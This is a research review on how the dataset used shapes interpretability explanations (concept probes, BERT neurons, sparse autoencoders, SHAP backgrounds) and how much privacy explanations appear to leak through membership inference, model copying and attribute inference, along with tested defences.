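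The two vectors can identify the same things even if their similarity is low. If one column of the data is a copy of another, the weights (3, 0) and (0, 3) make identical predictions despite having a cosine similarity of 0. The explanations would still differ. If the model uses only the first column, moving along the first vector changes its output, while moving along the second does not. Using the Pascal vector for "dog" to find dogs in ADE20k would test more directly whether the two vectors identify the same things.

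Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the two datasets contain different kinds of photographs. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, or roughly 1,200 photographs versus 100. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole bedroom.

An explanation can also only use concepts labelled in the probe dataset, so it can't mention ice rinks if none are labelled. The available concepts may be poor ones. In one explanation, the concepts for "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder for a network to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the classifier recognises bathrooms by first finding toilets. The comparison is slightly biased against the concepts, because Ramaswamy and colleagues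 tested them with simple linear classifiers built on an existing network.

A large vocabulary of concepts doesn't help people much either. In a study of 125 people, participants spotted 72% of the concepts in a photograph when they had a list of eight to check, and 57% when they had 32. Those given eight concepts correctly worked out the classifier's prediction 65% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only example photographs.

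### Matching the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset with a distribution similar to that of the training data. They concede that this is hard, because few large datasets have concept labels. It is even harder when the company that trained the model keeps its data private, because outsiders can't compare the two datasets.

Their appendix describes a partial substitute that requires access to the model but not to its training data. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on the probe photographs to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained network agreed with the original on 75.7% of images for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. For a bird classifier and photographs from the same collection as its training data, the figure was 89.3%. A low figure is a sign that explanations built from the probe photographs will miss much of what the model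 does. But the figure depends on the number of photographs as well as their similarity to the training data. Pascal has only about 28 photographs per scene class and ADE20k about 54, so the retrained layer had less to learn from in Pascal.

Matching the probe dataset to the training data may also be the wrong aim. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that these explanations apply only to images like those in the probe dataset, so a hospital has reason to probe a classifier with its own scans. The study tested each method on a single model, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

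### One neuron in four text collections

Explanations of language models can also change with the data used to produce them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset began with dates and described events, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

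Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues used four text collections with about 625,000 sentences in total and had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten top sentences. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the collections.

They also included two controls: sets of randomly chosen sentences, and sets of top sentences for random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so the patterns were not just imagined. However, they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, so a clear pattern in the top sentences is no evidence that a neuron has a special role.

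The way BERT arranges sentences partly explains this. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest in any direction are often neighbours with a common topic. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in each have different topics.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of the combinations of neuron and word. The share is small, but chance would produce a steady trend in one collection only 1.7% of the time, and almost never in all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

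### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features in different text?

Many researchers now study directions instead of neurons, and find them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rebuild a language model's internal activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. The choice of text matters both in training the autoencoder and in naming its features afterward.

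To measure how the training text affects an autoencoder's features, researchers need to know how much the features vary when the text stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. A large autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of its features across seeds, and a smaller one trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. If a study changed the text and found 30% agreement, that would be weak evidence that the text mattered unless the study also measured agreement between seeds on the same text.

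*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* includes the control. The other studies in the table vary the text or its amount.

| Study | Language model | What changed | Features in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAE Training Dataset Influence* | GPT-2 small | Random seed | About 55% |
| *SAE Training Dataset Influence* | GPT-2 small | Text collection | 6% to 29% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Text collection | 26% to 59% |
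| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 5 million tokens instead of 500 million | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 50 million tokens instead of 500 million | 29% |

The studies count matches differently, so only rows from the same study are comparable. On GPT-2 small, changing the text altered the features much more than changing the seed did. Agreement was lowest between web text and TinyStories, a synthetic collection. The GPT-2 small results are the most direct evidence that the text matters, but they come from one small, old model.

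Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They suppose that a model has a fixed stock of true features, and prove that under certain conditions an autoencoder with m dictionary entries will recover feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of texts in which feature i is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. Two autoencoders trained on different text should therefore share the features that are common in both. In the experiments, features common in both collections were more likely to match. Principal component analysis, an older way to find directions, gave at most 15% agreement on the same collections. But some of the five collections overlap, which probably raised the agreement for those pairs.

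The theory also fits results from specialised text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers. These accounted for about 15% to 20% more of the variation in Gemma 2's activity than general-purpose ones of the same size, and had features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. A feature that is too rare in web text for an autoencoder to learn may be common enough in medical text.

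An autoencoder can also reconstruct a model's activity well without learning stable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that training on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reconstructed Gemma's activity almost as well as training on 500 million, but only 2% of the features closely matched. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that another researcher using different text would find the same features.

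If the original training text is private, the model can generate a substitute. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on text written by the language model being studied. For Pythia 2.8B, autoencoders trained from two random seeds shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% to 22% when trained on instruction datasets. But in all five models where the paper compared the model's own text with The Pile, a large public text collection, The Pile produced more agreement between seeds. Ordinary web text may already resemble the private data closely enough to serve as a substitute.

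Even a stable feature may not keep its meaning on new text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined features of Gemma 2 that seemed to indicate whether a question was answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently to questions from other domains.

### SHAP and its background sample

SHAP fills in unrevealed features using a background sample of rows, usually taken from the training data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing this sample changes the quantity SHAP estimates.

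For a linear model, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the model is

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the background is a single row r. Revealing feature i replaces rᵢ with xᵢ, so the output changes by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). The other terms stay the same, so the order of revealing makes no difference, and this is the SHAP value. For a larger background, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that one can calculate the values for each row separately and average them. The result is SHAP's usual formula for a linear model, with mᵢ as the mean of feature i in the background:

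φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

For example, a lender's model might add 2 points to an applicant's score for every £1,000 of income. If the background consists of all applicants, with a mean income of £30,000, the explanation for an applicant who earns £40,000 assigns income 2 × (40 − 30) = +20 points. If the background consists of approved applicants, with a mean income of £55,000, it assigns income 2 × (40 − 55) = −30 points. Income counts in the applicant's favour in one explanation and against them in the other, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

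The order of importance can change too, as it did for the model 2·x₁ + x₂ when column means replaced zeros. If a model has interactions, two backgrounds with the same means can still give attributions with opposite signs. For the model x₁ × x₂ and the input (1, 1), each feature gets −0.5 if the background rows are (0, 0) and (2, 2), but +0.5 if they are (0, 2) and (2, 0). Both columns average 1 in both backgrounds, so reporting only the means would not distinguish them.

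### Errors, or answers to different questions?

Both explanations of the applicant's income are correct. The first compares the applicant with everyone who applied, and the second with only the successful applicants. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that the background should depend on which comparison the user wants. Someone who was refused a loan probably wants to be compared with successful applicants. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) makes a similar point about SHAP's averages, asking "average with respect to which distribution?"

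This defence doesn't apply to differences caused by sampling. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000 and the lender draws 100 applicants at random as the background. The sample mean then has a standard error of £2,000, equivalent to 4 points. An applicant on £31,000 should get +2 points for income, but about three samples in ten would give a negative value. The lender would be using each sample to answer the same question, so the wrong sign is an error, and a larger background would make it less common.

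The defence also works less well for neurons. "Neuron 221 detects song titles" is a claim about BERT that doesn't mention Quora, and the other collections count against it. It is true that, among Quora questions, the neuron responds most strongly to those about songs, but this narrower claim would interest few people. Similarly, a list of concepts that correlate with the hockey arena prediction in Pascal can be accurate without showing how the classifier recognises an arena.

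The choice of background data matters more in practice when the candidates differ more. According to *RelShap* (2026), drawing the background from the training rows or the full dataset makes a negligible difference, as long as the two have similar distributions. The paper also cites earlier work showing that a heavily skewed or deliberately manipulated background can badly distort SHAP values.

A lender could hide discrimination by choosing which background data to use. Suppose its model subtracts 10 points from every woman's score. The explanation attributes −5 points to a female applicant's sex if the background is half women, and 0 if it is all women. The zero is correct as a comparison with other women, but anyone checking the model for discrimination needs a background that includes men.

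## Does the dataset decide how much an explanation appears to leak?

The dataset largely decides how much an explanation appears to leak. In one study, explanations of a model trained on Texas hospital stays helped reveal which patients were in the training data, while explanations of a census model did not help reveal whose records it was trained on. But an attack's success rate can overstate how much the explanation leaks, because much of the success may come from the model's predictions or from how common an attribute is in the dataset.

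### Three risks and a subtraction

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, compared 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, and distinguish three risks:

- **Membership inference:** an outsider works out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if the outsider already knows what the record contains. In a table of diabetic patients, for example, being in the table reveals the diagnosis.
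- **Model extraction:** an outsider builds a copy of the model, which mainly harms its owner.
- **Model inversion:** an outsider recovers a private record or a hidden attribute such as race. The victim may be someone who only asked for an explanation and was never in the training data.

For all three, the leakage due to an explanation is a difference:

leakage = attack success with the explanation − attack success without it

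Both attackers must see the same predictions, send the same number of queries and have the same background knowledge. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' (2026) study of brain recordings, membership inference was 58% accurate without counterfactual explanations and 77% accurate with them, a leakage of 19 percentage points.

This subtraction isn't possible in many studies, because they improve the attack at the same time as they add the explanation. Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-100 models by altering the pixels that an explanation ranked highest or lowest and tracking the model's confidence. With seven explanation methods, they reached an AUC of about 0.92 to 0.93. (AUC is the probability that a training record gets a higher score than a new one, so 0.5 is chance.) But Oksuz and colleagues point out that a version of the attack without explanations also did much better than older attacks,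 so the explanations don't account for all of the improvement.

### Six datasets, one attack

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested membership inference with plain gradients on six datasets. Half the records in each test came from the model's training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack labelled a record as a training record if its gradient scores varied little across features.

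Training tends to push the model's decision boundary away from the training records, which makes the output less sensitive to small changes in them. For example, every gradient in a logistic regression contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 when the output p is 0.99 and 0.24 when p is 0.6, so confident predictions have much smaller scores.

The second-to-last column of the table is a baseline calculated for this report from the model's training and test accuracies. It is the accuracy of an attacker who has no explanation but knows each record's true label, and guesses "training record" whenever the model is right. This equals (training accuracy + 1 − test accuracy)/2.

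| Dataset | Features | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack without explanation | Attack with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 62.5% | Succeeded |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 73% | Succeeded |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 84% | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 70% | Ineffective |
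| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 51.5% | No better than guessing |
| Adult | 104 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 50% | No better than guessing |

Adult has 104 features here because the experiment turned its categories into yes-or-no columns.

The Adult and Hospital models did about as well on new records as on their training data, so they had memorised little that an explanation could reveal. Shokri and colleagues also found that the same attack became more successful the longer they trained a model and the more it overfitted.

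Apparent leakage depends on the attack as well as the train–test gap, so a dataset can look safe only because researchers tried the wrong attack. The gradient attack failed on CIFAR-100, even though that dataset has by far the largest gap. Shokri and colleagues attribute the failure to gradients that vary widely between images, which hides any difference between training images and new ones. The CIFAR-100 model had still memorised a great deal, as the 84% baseline shows, and Liu's attack later succeeded on the same dataset.

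Even on Purchase and Texas, where the attack succeeded, Shokri and colleagues did no better by combining the explanation with the prediction and the model's loss (a measure of its error on the record) than by using the strongest of the three alone. By the definition above, the leakage due to the explanation was about zero. Explanations would matter more if a service returned only a label and an explanation, keeping its confidence scores secret.

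### Features, classes and rows

Among these six datasets, those with more features also tend to have more classes, so the table can't separate the two effects. Shokri and colleagues therefore generated artificial datasets with 1 to 10,000 features and either 2 or 100 classes. Each had 20,000 records, half of them for training.

With up to about 100 features, the size of the gradients had almost no relation to whether a record was in the training data. A relation appeared between roughly 1,000 and 10,000 features, then weakened as the network began to fail even on its training records. One reason it appeared is that the same number of records is sparser in a space with more dimensions, so the network's decision boundary can lie in more places. Larger and smaller networks showed the same pattern over different ranges.

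The number of classes had little direct effect on this relation, but it affected memorisation. With two classes and few features, the network was almost perfect on both training and new records, while with 100 classes it was always poor on new records. More classes also mean fewer examples of each. The Purchase models had about 100 training records per class, compared with about 1,250 for Adult.

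The number of training records also matters, though nobody has explained why. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 records, the gradient attack stopped working on Purchase but worked better on Texas, where it beat the prediction-based attack. LIME and SmoothGrad gave the attacker no useful information on either dataset. Shokri and colleagues suspect that this is a flaw in those two methods, which query the model on altered inputs unlike its training data and so may miss what it has memorised.

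For counterfactual explanations, the attacker can use the distance between a record and its counterfactual to infer whether the record was in the training data, since training records tend to lie further from the decision boundary. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) reached an AUC of 0.679 on HELOC, a table of home-equity applications, with one method of generating counterfactuals. In several of their settings on Adult and Diabetes, the AUC stayed close to chance. HELOC has only 23 columns, so having few features doesn't guarantee safety.

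### Explanations that include training records

Adult and Hospital look much less safe when the explanation is a list of training records. One such method retrains the model without each record in turn and lists the records that most influenced the prediction. A training record often has a strong influence on its own prediction, so someone who submits one can get the same record back and learn that it was in the training data.

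Shokri and colleagues measured how often training records appeared in their own explanations, using logistic regressions trained on about 2,000 records. When the explanation named five records, this happened for 21% of the training records in Adult, 63% in Hospital and 24% in Dog/Fish, a set of ImageNet photographs.

Rare records were often more exposed. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the Hospital data, and all of them appeared in their own explanations. Birds made up 0.6% of Dog/Fish, and 84% of them appeared in theirs. But only 1% of people under 20 in Adult did, because nearly all of them earn less than $50,000 and the model could predict that without memorising anyone. A single average for each dataset would hide these differences.

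The same study also tried to recover as many training records as possible, and recovered 99.4% of Dog/Fish but only 4.6% of Adult and 4.0% of Hospital. The number of features limits how many records the procedure can find, so this gap doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in vulnerability. Dog/Fish had more features (2,048) than records (1,800), so the limit didn't matter. Adult had 104 features and 2,000 records, so the procedure couldn't have recovered more than about 5%.

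*On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi et al., 2026) examined seven explanation methods whose output contains at least one unaltered value from the training data. All seven were vulnerable to membership inference, and four let an attacker extract training data. The attacks' success still depended on the dataset and the type of model.

### Why 0.1% needs thousands of records

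Average accuracy can hide a serious leak. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 10,000 patients, and an attack identifies 1% of those patients with certainty and guesses on everyone else. Its accuracy is 50.25%, which looks harmless, but it has exposed 100 patients.

Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate (the share of training records it identifies) at a low false-positive rate (the share of other records it wrongly labels as training records). On HELOC, Pawelczyk's attack found 5.13% of training records at a false-positive rate of 1%, about five times as many as guessing would find. Liu's attack on CIFAR-100 found 2.2% to 3.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

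A study needs thousands of records from outside the training data to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 300 records, the lowest rate it can observe above zero is 0.33%, from a single false positive. Observing zero doesn't establish a low rate, because an attack with a true rate of 1% would produce no false positives on 300 records about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, a study needs about 3,000 records with no false positives. With 10,000 records, an attack with a true rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false positives, give or take three, which is enough for a rough estimate.

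This excludes several standard tabular datasets. German Credit has 1,000 rows and Breast Cancer has 569, and some of those rows are needed for training. Adult and CIFAR are large enough if researchers don't test on only a small sample.

Even a rate of 0.1% may be less impressive in practice, where most of the people an attacker checks were probably not in the training data. If only one in 100 of them were, an attack as good as Liu's would wrongly identify roughly three to five people as being in the training data for every person it identified correctly. Some attacks also consider only records that look easy to identify, and Oksuz and colleagues want studies of these attacks to report what share of the records they cover.

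### Copying the model

Explanations seem to help with copying some image models much more than others. Yan and colleagues (2022) trained copies on a model's predictions, with and without its explanations. According to Oksuz and colleagues, adding the explanations raised the copies' accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100.

Explanations may reveal a lot about a model even if they make a copy of it only slightly more accurate on MNIST. Digits are easy to classify, so a copy trained on predictions alone is probably very accurate. If it gets 98% of digits right, explanations can add at most two percentage points.

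Counting the queries needed to copy a model leads to a very different conclusion about the same dataset. Milli and colleagues (2019) copied a convolutional network trained on MNIST and reached 95% accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned labels. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

However, a label is a single value, while the gradient for an MNIST image contains 784 numbers, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840. The advantage of gradients therefore depends on how many features the dataset has. For a linear model, one gradient reveals all the weights. Without gradients, an attacker who sees numerical outputs needs one query per feature plus one for the constant term, which is 24 queries for HELOC's 23 columns and 3,073 for a CIFAR image.

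Processing the gradients can remove this advantage on some datasets but not on others. Miura and colleagues (2024) copied a CIFAR-10 model to 81.13% accuracy using 2.5 million queries with plain gradients, compared with 20 million without them. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also helped on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN house numbers, but not as much on CIFAR-10.

Copying a model trained on tabular data can look easier than it is. Aïvodji and colleagues (2020) used counterfactual explanations and 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed about 93% of the time with a model trained on the Adult dataset. Three-quarters of the people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so a copy that always predicted an income below $50,000 would also agree with the model most of the time. A logistic regression is almost as accurate as a neural network on Adult, so there may be little complexity to copy.

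High agreement on a dataset's own rows also doesn't prove that the copy works like the original, just as two models that use different columns can agree on every row when one column duplicates the other. Khouna and colleagues (2025) therefore also compared their reconstructed decision trees with the originals on inputs drawn at random from the whole range of possible values, which can reach branches that no row in the test data uses.

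The comparison by Oksuz and colleagues includes only one study on graphs, by Ma and colleagues (2025). On NCI109, a set of molecules, explanations raised the agreement between the copied model and the original by 11.59 percentage points. The gain varied with the explanation method and the type of graph network.

### Recovering race and sex from a table

In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) trained an attack model to guess a person's race or sex from the explanation of a prediction about that person. They used Adult, COMPAS, a dataset of law students and the Taiwanese credit dataset, and concluded that an attacker can learn more from explanations than from predictions.

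Their scores support this only in part. The table shows F1 scores for race with Integrated Gradients. "Included" means that race was one of the model's inputs. The scores for predictions come from an earlier study by Aalmoes and colleagues that used the same set-up, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

| Dataset | Race included: explanation | Race included: prediction | Race left out: explanation | Race left out: prediction |
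|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Adult | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Law school | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With race among the inputs, the explanations leak a lot on COMPAS, a little on Adult and nothing measurable on the other two. When race is not an input, they add almost nothing on any of the datasets. In that case, the explanation beats the prediction by at most 0.05 across all four explanation methods and both attributes.

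The high scores are also weaker evidence of leakage than they seem, because F1 depends on how common the attribute is. About 86% of the people in Adult are white. An attacker who guessed that everyone was white would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.86, for an F1 score of 2 × 0.86/1.86, or about 0.92. The scores of 0.94 and 0.90 in the last two columns are close to that.

Another problem with the "race" scores for Taiwanese credit is that the table has no column for race. Allana and colleagues, who followed the same procedure in 2025, used age for this table, split at 40, so the scores probably refer to age as well.

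Race leaks when it is an input because several methods multiply by the difference between the input and a baseline value. Anyone who knows a linear model's weight wᵢ and the column's mean mᵢ can solve SHAP's formula, wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), for the private value xᵢ. With the lender's 2 points per £1,000 and a mean income of £30,000, a score of +20 reveals an income of £40,000. Toma and Kikuchi (2024) showed that exact SHAP values for a linear regression reveal the whole record.

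The formula also suggests why datasets differ. If the model gives race a weight of zero, race gets a score of zero for everyone and its column in the explanation reveals nothing. A column leaks through its own score only if the model uses it, and how much the model uses it depends partly on the dataset. In experiments with more complex models, including ones on commercial services from Google and Microsoft, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) likewise recovered important features more reliably than unimportant ones.

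The explanation method can matter as much as the dataset. On the law school table, when sex was among the inputs, the F1 score for inferring sex was 0.56 with Integrated Gradients and 0.99 with SmoothGrad.

### Recovering pictures and connections

A heatmap preserves the layout of an image, so it can help reconstruct the image. Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that adding heatmaps to predictions improved reconstructions, and that heatmaps for several classes helped more than a heatmap for one.

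The amount of leakage depends on the images in the dataset. In MNIST, the background pixels are zero, so a gradient times input heatmap is also zero there and shows the shape of the digit whatever the network has learned. A photograph can't be recovered just from where the heatmap is zero.

The usual measures of success can also mislead because they compare the reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel. A completely black picture would match most of an MNIST image. For photographs of faces, Oksuz and colleagues note that a high similarity score may come mostly from the background, while an imperfect reconstruction may still identify the person. They recommend testing whether the reconstruction reveals the private fact, such as someone's identity.

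In a network of people or articles, the private fact may be a connection, which an explanation of a graph neural network can reveal indirectly. Suppose a model classifies an article in Cora, and the explanation credits the word "backpropagation", which doesn't occur in the article. If the method credits only words that are present, the word must come from a neighbouring article, which narrows down the possible links. On a Bitcoin trading platform, an explanation could similarly give a clue about who had rated whom.

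There is too little evidence to say whether explanations leak more with network data than with tables or images. Nguyen and colleagues list one privacy paper that used Cora and a Bitcoin trust network, and none of the four recovery studies that Oksuz and colleagues compare uses a network. The molecule result concerns copying a model, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

### Defences tested on four tables

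Allana and colleagues tested three defences against Duddu and Boutet's attack: training the model on synthetic records, training it with differential privacy, and adding random noise to the finished explanations.

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's record has little effect on the result of training. Smaller values of its strength parameter, ε, give more protection. The table shows the largest fall in attack success that each defence achieved for Integrated Gradients across all settings and both sensitive attributes.

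| Dataset | Synthetic records | Differential privacy | Noise on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.33% | 0.40% | 49.47% |
| Hospital | 2.00% | 0.82% | 46.13% |
| COMPAS | 2.16% | 4.03% | 40.14% |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.45% | 2.15% | 8.45% |

Noise is clearly the most effective of the three, but the differences between the datasets are weak evidence of how well it works. The attack on the Taiwanese table started closest to guessing, so noise had less of the attack's success to remove. A headline figure of 49.47% depends on choosing a table on which the undefended explanation leaked badly.

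These are also best cases. Synthetic records reduced the attack's success in only 48% of the tests, and differential privacy in 44%. In the worst case, LIME on Hospital, synthetic records increased it by 26.74%. Noise reduced the attack's success in 119 of 128 tests, or 93%. The paper also gives 93% as the figure for all 352 tests, which can't be right given the lower rates for synthetic records and differential privacy.

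The failure of differential privacy is not very surprising, because it protects people in the training data, while this attack targets the person who receives the explanation. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the sex feature a score of zero for everyone coded 0 and usually a nonzero score for everyone coded 1, however the model was trained.

For membership inference, differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds on any dataset. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, explain that it extends to any explanation calculated from the protected model. Apart from a tiny allowance for failure, it limits an attack as follows:

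true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of the training records. With ε = 5, the limit is about 15%, which wouldn't rule out a result like Liu's.

The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the dataset, but how much accuracy the model loses does. With ε close to 1, the protected models learned almost nothing worth explaining. The Adult model's accuracy fell from 84.58% to 76.14%, only slightly above the 75.9% it would get by always answering "under $50,000". The COMPAS and Hospital models did no better than always giving the more common answer, and the Taiwanese model did worse.

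Allana and colleagues report that the noise left the faithfulness scores almost unchanged, even where it made the attack little better than guessing. But noise strong enough to hide a person's sex should also make the explanation's score for sex hard to read, so the faithfulness measures may not have been sensitive enough to detect the damage. Scoring a set of purely random explanations would have tested this.

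An attacker could also request the same explanation many times. If the noise is fresh each time, averaging 100 copies reduces it tenfold. Oksuz and colleagues criticise the field for testing such defences mostly against attackers who don't adapt.

Noise doesn't protect against every attack, either. In another study by Yan and colleagues (2023), a simple disturbance of the explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

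### Public data as a stand-in for private records

Anyone can download the Adult dataset, so finding out who is in it doesn't require an attack. Manna and Sett argue that combining privacy with explanations is hardly worth studying on open training data, and they chose chest X-rays as their example. Public data can still be used to show that an attack works, but the risk measured on it may be higher or lower than the risk for private records.

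These experiments may overstate how much explanations leak because the attacker knows so much. Duddu and Boutet gave their attacker 15% of each dataset, including each person's race and sex, to train the attack model. For Adult, that is about 7,300 people from the same survey as the victims. Someone attacking a hospital's model might have no comparable records, or only records from another hospital with different patients.

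The risk for private records could also be higher than these tables suggest. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit have few columns, and models trained on them memorise little. A hospital's records may have thousands of columns and include patients with rare conditions, which makes them more like the Texas data, where membership inference succeeded. A type of model that looks safe on Adult may therefore leak when a hospital trains it on patient records.

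Using public images can also make it harder to separate training data from new data. The Dog/Fish photographs came from ImageNet, and the experiment processed them with a network already trained on ImageNet. A photograph held out from the final stage of training may have been used in the earlier stage, so it may not be new to the model.

A hospital can avoid most of these problems by attacking its own model before releasing any explanations. It knows which patients were in the training data, so it can check every guess the attack makes, even though it doesn't know the correct explanation for a prediction.
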